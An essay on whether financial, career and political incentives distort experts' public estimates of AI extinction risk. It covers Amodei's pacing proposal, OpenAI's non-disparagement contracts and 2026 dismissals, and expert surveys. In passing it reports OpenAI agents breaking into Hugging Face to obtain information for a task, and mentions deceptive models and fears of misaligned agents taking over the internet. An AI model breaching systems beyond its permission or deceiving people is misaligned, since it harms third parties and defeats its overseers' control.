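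His investors had no particular reason to reward alarm about extinction, since shares in a data center are worthless if everyone dies and do best if AI grows quickly and safely. If investment distorts what experts say, we would expect experts who own AI shares to predict earlier dates for advanced AI than their colleagues do, but not higher probabilities of catastrophe. This is a reason to discount an investor's early date more than the same investor's warning about extinction.

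### How a company might profit from danger

AI companies could benefit from warnings in several ways. In *The Batch*, Ng describes danger as a form of advertising, because investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also let a company present its own product as the safe one. Alexander describes another theory, in which talk of extinction distracts the public from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use. But he considers the most popular explanation to be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests.

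A safety rule can help a company that has to follow it if the rule hurts competitors more. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.5% of it, while a startup with $100 million loses half. If several startups close and their customers bring the large company more than $50 million a year in extra profit, the large company gains overall. An exemption for small developers would remove most of this advantage, so a company that supports one is probably not trying to exclude startups. Ng said that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including those that release their models openly. He also noted that people can profit from new rules by selling help with compliance.

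In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Noah (2026) makes a related complaint in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Sacks wanted fewer rules, whereas Noah thinks that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Noah's position does not depend on the warnings being false or insincere.

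The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on the public. In his account, technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things that nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. That would make their bias sincere. The companies may have made the idea of extinction more popular, but Ball's own history of it suggests they did not invent it, since he mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

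In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) also rejects the idea that the warnings are only marketing. He thinks company insiders believe what they say, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe it. He points out that almost everyone working on AI safety belongs to the same community, the rationalists, a movement concerned with reasoning well that grew partly around Yudkowsky's writing. If that community has distorted its members' beliefs, listeners would need to discount their estimates even though no company planned it.

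Alexander rejects all the corporate theories. He argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, citing the 2024 survey of AI researchers along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. He also mentions researchers who gave up valuable shares when they resigned. This is good evidence that company pay did not create the concern, although Hinton is a weaker example because he worked at Google until 2023. Companies could still exploit a fear that others sincerely hold, and unaffiliated experts can also have incentives, such as grants or attention. Alexander has no AI company to promote, but he co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his reputation depends partly on people taking the danger seriously.

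His evidence about timing is stronger. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI. He did not work in the technology industry then. By 2017 he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI and was saying publicly that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei hired that year, proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. A financial interest in Anthropic cannot explain views that Amodei held years before the company existed. It could still have kept him from abandoning them, or influenced what he now wants governments to do about the risk.

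Alexander's remaining argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is a good argument against the advertising theory, because a company that says its product might kill everyone invites strict laws and may frighten its customers. It is weaker against the theory of regulatory capture, because a rule that hurts the industry as a whole can still help the leading company.

Other technology executives' behavior also counts against the advertising theory. If warnings of extinction reliably sold AI, more executives would have used them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence arriving soon. They may have thought that warnings would bring regulation.

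Sam Altman's record fits the advertising theory better. In 2015, when he was helping to found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, after OpenAI had become famous, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in 2024 he wrote an essay on the future of AI that did not mention extinction. A founder who used fear to attract money and staff might well drop it once he had both. But Altman may also have changed his mind as he learned more about the technology, and by 2024 he had more reason to avoid worrying regulators. It's hard to say which of his statements came closest to his private estimate.

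Each of these motives should leave a different pattern in what people say and do.

| Motive | What it rewards saying | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The danger is too large to ignore | Estimates rise after the first grant, or barely fall after good news |
| Investment | Powerful AI is near | People who own AI shares give earlier dates but not higher risks |
| Advertising | Our product is powerful enough to be dangerous | Warnings peak before product launches and share sales |
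| Distraction | Extinction matters more than present harms | The company says little about present harms |
| Regulatory capture | Only careful companies should build this | The company backs rules that burden rivals and resists rules that bind itself |
| None (honest concern) | Whatever the speaker believes | The speaker said the same before having a stake, and accepts costs that rivals avoid |

### The call to pace the frontier

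Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave critics a good opportunity to test these theories. He called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development around that summer, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI systems might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

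Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

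The plan resembles what Amodei and Hedley were discussing in 2017, which supports the view that Amodei is sincere. Karpf, one of his sharper critics, also believes he means what he writes. But Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Hedgeweek reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in its planned share sale.

Investors who took an essay calling for slower progress literally would expect slower growth and more regulation, and might pay less for shares. The essay works as advertising only if investors believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful but doubt that anyone will slow it down, as some may. Quartz had already described an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, as partly "a positioning statement". Even so, a company that only wanted to impress investors could have boasted about its models without asking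 governments to limit them.

The essay doesn't fit the distraction theory well either. Amodei's list of risks includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as well as losing control of AI. Anthropic had also just published a report on how people had misused its models for fraud and surveillance, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Amodei is hardly hiding present harms in general, though he may still be drawing attention away from plagiarism and water use, which his list omits.

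The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since the company wants the government to make its competitors adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Trent thinks that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already there. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The timing also fits, because a slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader most. Amodei thought that proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and called for slower progress in 2026, when by Karpf's account it was ahead.

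Amodei explains the change differently. He says the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, so extra time would have achieved little. By 2026, he says, models could act on their own and deceive people, which made extra time useful. Both his company's position and the technology had changed by then, so the timing cannot show which one changed his mind. It would be more informative to see whether he still wants to slow down if Anthropic falls behind.

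Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival AI developers, agreed with the call within hours. We would expect them to object if the plan mainly helped Anthropic against them. Their support fits a plan that protects the leading companies from newcomers, but it also fits a shared fear of what they are building. Agreeing required almost nothing of them, because no one had yet written any rules.

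The fact that Anthropic did not slow down by itself is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks. If one company slows down and the others don't, it loses its lead and the danger hardly falls. An executive who cared only about profit would refuse to slow down alone, but so might one who was terrified. Sacrifices that a company makes without waiting for its rivals are more useful evidence. Accepting the embedded evaluators is one such sacrifice, though probably a small one. Karpf argues that supervisors who work inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill are likely to end up serving the company.

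Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the development of the most capable models. He reported that the evaluators had started work and that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the other principles voluntarily. He also said the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices would be good evidence of sincerity if outsiders could check how large they were. He still rejected a complete halt as neither possible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

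Amodei's financial interest is therefore a better reason to distrust his choice of remedy than his statement that the danger is real. He has described the danger in similar terms since before he had a company, but his company's success depends heavily on which rules governments adopt. We should be able to learn more about his motives from the details of any law he supports than from the essays. Regulatory capture would become a more convincing explanation if Anthropic opposed exemptions for small developers or wanted to choose its own evaluators, and a less convincing one if it accepted evaluators whom the government appoints and pays, and limits that delay its own most profitable models.

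## What a warning costs and what reassurance earns

As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can publish his fears about AI with little risk to his job. People further down in AI companies have more to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticizing the company, and even from acknowledging the ban, according to the Vox reporting quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

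### A price on criticism

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. His refusal put at risk shares reportedly worth about $2 million, which he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He wanted to stay free to criticize the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little afraid of media attention. Few people would risk that much for publicity they didn't want, so his refusal is good evidence that his concern was sincere.

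He kept the shares because OpenAI changed its policy after the terms became public. On May 23, 2024, it told former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also apologized, dropped the clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception could still have bound senior people who had negotiated mutual clauses. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents containing the threat carried his signature and those of other executives, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

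Former employees bound by OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement could still give a high estimate of AI risk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a version that prohibited disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee could have told a newspaper that AI had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, but not that OpenAI had rushed a safety test. The agreement therefore suppressed evidence more than it lowered estimates.

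This can make a warning look weaker than it is. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter about the risks. His one specific complaint in the press was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the charges might have felt thin because, as the letter said, agreements with the company prevented employees from saying more. The signatories may instead have had little more to tell, and readers couldn't know which was true.

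Penalties for warning also make silence less reassuring. In the earlier example of an expert with nothing at stake, a warning raised the listener's estimate from 10% to 47%, and silence lowered it to about 2%. Suppose a contract suppresses half of her warnings, whether or not the danger is serious. Her warning still raises the estimate to 47%, but her silence lowers it only to about 7%. People who know about such contracts should give company employees' warnings full weight and be less reassured by their silence.

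### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups examining the incident. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

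OpenAI told CBS News that three researchers it had dismissed had violated its procedures for handling sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said each researcher had broken the rules more than once, and not only in dealing with outside evaluators. But it gave no specifics, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

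The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case concerned an executive's email. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three explain that she had access to the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

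Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the company has reason to deny that it punishes safety work and the researchers have reputations to protect. But OpenAI probably didn't fire them just for being worried about AI. The researchers say 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development that summer, so signing it can't explain why the company chose these three. If OpenAI was punishing anything besides rule-breaking, it was more likely punishing contact with outsiders than a high estimate of the risk.

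Dismissals can frighten other employees whatever the reason. An employee who doesn't know which rule her colleagues broke will probably avoid doing anything similar. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to calm such fears with an internal memo, in which a research leader agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

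People inside the companies kept talking to reporters, but anonymously. In November, Axios published a report about safety disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). Google DeepMind employees in London complained that month that legally binding restrictions kept them from speaking openly about AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Leaving can be expensive too. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

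### Ridicule, funding and access

A university researcher who warns about AI may lose the respect of colleagues, though she doesn't risk stock options. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of AI catastrophe "preposterous". Ng blamed such fears for the proposal to license AI work, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea". Both remarks appear in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. A junior researcher who hopes people like these will review her papers has a reason to keep a high estimate of the risk to herself.

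Researchers who put a number on the risk attract particular scorn. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at 10% or more. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Hubinger was sincere but complained that the figure seemed "plucked out of thin air". A researcher can avoid this criticism by calling the risk "real" or "not negligible", but then her audience can't tell whether she means 2% or 40%. It is also hard to tell whether she fears looking unscientific or believes that nobody can calculate the number, as it was with the climate scientists who left ice-sheet collapse out of their projections.

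Fear of another AI winter, and of losing funding, discourages researchers from predicting that powerful AI will come soon. It doesn't discourage them from saying that such AI would be dangerous when it came, but colleagues can object that these warnings also threaten progress. TheWrap reports that LeCun accused the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped write an open letter calling for a pause in AI research, of risking "catastrophe" by potentially holding back progress. Colleagues may therefore see someone who warns about AI as a threat to their field, as well as mistaken.

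An adviser might also tone down her warnings to keep her access to officials. Sacks's attack on Anthropic in 2025 shows that warnings can anger people in government. But a warning can also help an expert gain access. NPR reported that Coxon's resignation caught the attention of lawmakers. An expert who wants access would sound calmer with officials who oppose new rules and more worried with those who want them. Neither episode involved an expert who changed an estimate to keep access.

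### When a dated warning fails

Suppose Joan Pickering believes there is a 20% chance of a dangerous milestone by the end of 2027, and says it could happen by then. On her estimate, there is an 80% chance that 2027 will end without it, in which case many people will remember her as wrong. If she expects this, she may prefer to name a later year or none at all.

Weather warnings provide some evidence on how much false alarms reduce trust. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's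 roads using a computer's advice. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. Participants followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

The comparison with AI is loose, because people receive tornado warnings repeatedly and soon learn whether each one was right. But it does suggest that Pickering would lose less trust if she gave the 20% along with the year. It also suggests that her failed warnings could make people distrust other experts, just as residents who stop listening to sirens ignore the accurate ones. A subheading in Ball's article is an example of this, dismissing people who work in AI because most of their predictions have been wrong.

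The penalty for the individual forecaster may still be small. Ehrlich won major awards after famines turned out smaller than he had predicted, and Kokotajlo remained a prominent forecaster after he moved his predicted dates later.

### Who gains from reassurance

Strict rules would cost many AI companies and their investors money, so they benefit when the public and lawmakers believe the risk is small. Some of them spend heavily on politics. In the United States, much of that money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

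That money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections.

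The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against him, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. By Stan's figures, the side that wanted regulation spent about $15 million and the other side just over $8 million. Bores still lost, to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety.

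By autumn, political groups seemed to think open support from the AI industry would hurt candidates. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. An expert who reassures the public may therefore please investors more than voters.

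The figures cover spending on elections, not on research, consulting or speeches, so they don't show that anyone paid an expert to sound calm. An expert can also oppose regulation while privately believing the danger is great, if she thinks the rules would fail or would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. But the spending shows that experts who favor light regulation can find wealthy allies, just as those who want strict rules can.

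### Dissent from the alarm

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Experts could then stand out by disagreeing, which fits the theory that rewards for contrarians change sides when the accepted view shifts. Later that year, TheWrap covered prominent researchers who had finally started pushing back. Ball complains that predictions of doom and utopia will always attract more clicks than accounts of AI as just a useful tool, but a sceptic can overcome this disadvantage by publicly challenging the alarmists.

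In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls challenging Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, to a public debate in the autumn of 2026 and then receiving many offers to host it from podcasters, debating societies and influencers. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and answered in writing. Someone who mainly wanted attention would probably have accepted.

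Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that skills as different as translation and forecasting have improved together, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He also lists times since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much and it then did. An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

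Pinker's record is a good reason to discount his doubts about what AI will be able to do. It doesn't weaken his point that experiments could slow down even a very intelligent machine, and it isn't evidence about his motives. His mistakes don't seem to have hurt his reputation much, since Alexander still calls him one of America's top public intellectuals. People whose reassurances prove wrong may lose as little standing as people whose warnings do.

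LeCun mainly argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that humans evolved this desire and that machines won't have it unless people build it in. Critics usually reply that a machine could seize resources because they help it reach some other goal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task, which supports this reply. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, attributes the incident to poor security, since OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its staff could have shut the agents down at any time.

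LeCun's position suited Meta, which gave away its models and could have suffered under a licensing system. But he had published his argument years before anyone seriously proposed licensing, so he can't have formed it in response to that dispute. Like Amodei, he now has an interest in a view he already held.

Gary Marcus's views suit Leading the Future's donors much less well. He has long argued that language models are unreliable because they imitate text without properly understanding the world, and in 2022 he pointed out that GPT-3 failed at simple addition, a failure later models have overcome. He also thinks humans are too numerous, scattered and resourceful for a machine to wipe out easily. Yet he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and asked the US Senate for stricter oversight, because he thinks unreliable AI is already harmful. His newsletter and books benefit from his reputation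 as a critic, but he was criticizing the field when many researchers resented him for it. There is no good evidence that rewards have moved the public statements of Marcus, LeCun or Pinker away from their private estimates.

The table lists the strongest pressures on each type of speaker. An upward "push" makes the stated danger larger or nearer. There is usually much better evidence that a reward or penalty exists than that it changed what anyone said.

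| Speaker | Main upward push | Main downward push | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employee | A large audience for a public warning | Loss of job, shares or freedom to speak | Downward: well, through contracts and dismissals, though both sides dispute the reason for those of 2026. Upward: a few posts with very uneven reach |
| Company head | Rules that burden rivals, and a product that seems powerful | Stricter laws, and nervous customers and investors | The financial interests are clear, but their effect on statements rests on timing and inference |
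| Academic | Interviews, and grants for some | Scorn from colleagues and fear of looking unscientific | Public examples of scorn and a parallel in climate science, but little direct evidence of changed estimates |
| Campaigner | Donations and an audience that is already worried | Loss of trust when a dated warning fails | Upward: partly, through data on funding and audiences. Downward: mostly by analogy with weather warnings |
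| Professional sceptic | Embarrassment when AI does what the sceptic said it couldn't | Attention for dissent, and wealthy allies who want light regulation | Political spending is well documented, but its influence on sceptics is not |

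## Comparing anonymous surveys with public statements

The most direct way to measure how much incentives distort experts' estimates would be to ask the same expert the same question twice, once for publication and once in confidence. If an expert tells a newspaper 30% but writes 15% on an untraceable form, the two answers differ by 0.89 in log odds. Different evidence or a different temperament can't explain that difference, because the same person gave both answers. Nobody appears to have published such a study about AI risk. Researchers have instead surveyed thousands of AI experts without publishing their names, and others have collected public statements by a few prominent people. Most of the people surveyed never appear in the news, so a gap between the surveys and the public statements could come from incentives, from who chooses to speak, or from both.

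Differences in who speaks publicly could by themselves produce a large gap between anonymous surveys and public statements. Suppose 45% of researchers privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and these researchers are three times as likely as the rest to give interviews. Then 71% of the researchers who give interviews will say 10% or more, even if all of them are sincere.

### The main surveys

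The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 edition. The survey went to around 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 responded. Each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three versions chosen at random. The first version covered any such outcome of AI advances (median 5%), the second only those that came from humans' inability to control AI (10%), and the third only those within the next 100 years (5%). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The mean for the first version was higher than the median, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very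 high answers, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next edition, conducted in December 2024 and released in 2026. Alexander cited this survey, in which over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of power. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 edition was larger. The response rate probably fell too, from 15% in 2023 to under 8%, since Grace mentions in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that tens of thousands of people did not respond in 2024.

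*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The team, at University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 completed responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 free-text answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk. On a separate question, 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

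People who work professionally on AI risk give much higher estimates than either group. At a February 2026 gathering of AI safety leaders, 59 participants agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median estimate of existential risk was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Participants who kept their answers private may have held different views, so these figures may not be typical even of the people at the gathering.

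| Survey | When people answered | Answers | Response rate | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% began it, 4.3% entered the analysis | Greatest worry, in their own words | 3.4% named existential risk |
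| Expert Survey 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | Probably under 8% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Over half gave at least 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Unknown | Probability of existential catastrophe | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### A small worry and a sizable probability

A researcher could honestly put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. Similarly, a driver may accept that she has a 1% chance of dying in a crash and say her biggest worry about her car is the cost of repairs. Even if all 4,260 researchers in the UCL survey had privately given extinction a 10% chance, it's possible that none would have named it as their greatest worry.

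The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified dangers (1.6%) and people losing their agency to machines (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of the answers, because some answers fell into more than one. That is slightly more than the largest single category, malicious use. But the categories about how people use AI can also be combined, and together they cover nearly 25% of the answers. Either way, extinction is not most AI researchers' main worry.

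The Expert Survey's question has the opposite weakness, because it can get a number from people who had never considered the matter. An open question shows what is already on respondents' minds. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as valuable for showing how researchers see the risks now, rather than as a prediction.

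Most researchers are positive about AI, but this is compatible with serious concern. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Researchers' answers to the open question show that extinction does not dominate their thinking. But estimates of 10% are common in the Expert Survey, so a named expert who gives that figure is not unusual.

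### Objections to the Expert Survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea of existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that AI Impacts, which ran it, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents answered a question about dangers such as misinformation and inequality before anything in the survey mentioned extinction. The survey also uses several wordings to check whether answers depend on phrasing.

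Survey answers depend to some extent on how the question is worded. The version about humans' inability to control AI had a median of 10%, while the version that covered every way AI could cause the same outcome had a median of 5%. The second version includes the first, so its probability can't be lower. The difference must come from the wording, and perhaps partly from chance, since different people answered each version. Answers also bunch at round numbers, so a small shift of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. In log odds that step is 0.75, almost as much as Pickering's exaggeration from 15% to 30%. A gap of that size between a survey and a public statement is therefore weak evidence that incentives distorted the statement.

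If many other sceptics declined as Dietterich did, the survey would overstate researchers' concern. Grace thinks this probably had little effect. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question continued to the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering, but many of them had probably gone before extinction first came up, on the third page. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Those people can hardly have joined out of concern about extinction.

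This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominated the survey, but it raises another doubt, because someone who can't remember ever thinking about a question doesn't have much of a private estimate to report. Her 5% may mean only that the danger seems unlikely but not absurd. If she later says 1% or 15% in an interview, she may simply have thought about it for the first time.

The claim that over half of researchers give at least 10% is more fragile than the medians from 2023. Suppose 52% of respondents in the 2024 survey gave at least 10%, but researchers with estimates that high were twice as likely to respond as the others. The true share among all the researchers invited would then be about 35%, which is still a large minority. There is no direct evidence of so strong a bias, but it would be hard to rule out with a response rate below 8%.

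The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. In 2023, people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk. Women were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

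The UCL survey is at least as exposed to these problems. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, which is about the share of invited people who ended up in the analysis, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share who began the survey. The share who began the 2023 Expert Survey was still twice as high. Grace paid respondents $50 each to encourage a broad range of people to reply. The UCL team paid nothing and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer.

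Some critics suspect that people who say 5% mean something far smaller. Grace cites an experiment by Karger and others in which participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were almost a million times lower than with the ordinary question. No one has proposed an incentive distortion nearly that large. Grace replies that someone who believed in a tiny risk and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1% instead of 5%, and that to Grace's knowledge researchers have seen the effect only once. This is a good answer to the concern about rounding, but a weaker one to the possibility that many people have no stable estimate at all and form one based on how the question is asked.

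Leaving out names does not remove every incentive either. Paid respondents may suspect that the organizers can link them to their answers, and they may want to please whoever is asking. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of people working on AI safety, one reader found the answers surprisingly high. Suggested explanations were that respondents knew the person running the survey considered the risk high, and that a discussion of the survey had influenced them before they replied. A researcher who doubts the danger might give a higher estimate than she believes in such a survey, even though the public will never see her name.

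### What well-known people say

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on earlier collections to list the public estimates of eleven well-known people, which range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). If we use the midpoint of any range given, the median is 20%, compared with 5% in the 2023 Expert Survey. If incentives explained all of this gap, which is 1.56 in log odds, the distortion would be very large.

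But such a list favors people with unusual views. Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky are famous partly because they consider catastrophe almost certain, and LeCun partly because he considers it absurd. The list leaves out researchers who think the risk is about 5% and seldom mention it. All eleven people on it might have given much the same estimates anonymously.

Their estimates also cover different periods and conditions. Evan Hubinger's 10% covers only the next decade. If the risk stayed the same in every decade, it would come to about 65% over a century, so Hubinger is much more worried than a survey respondent who gives 10% for the next 100 years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly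 put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with that figure, gave even odds to such measures, and thought they would cut the risk to 10% would have an overall estimate of 40%, which a headline would overstate if it gave the 70% without the condition.

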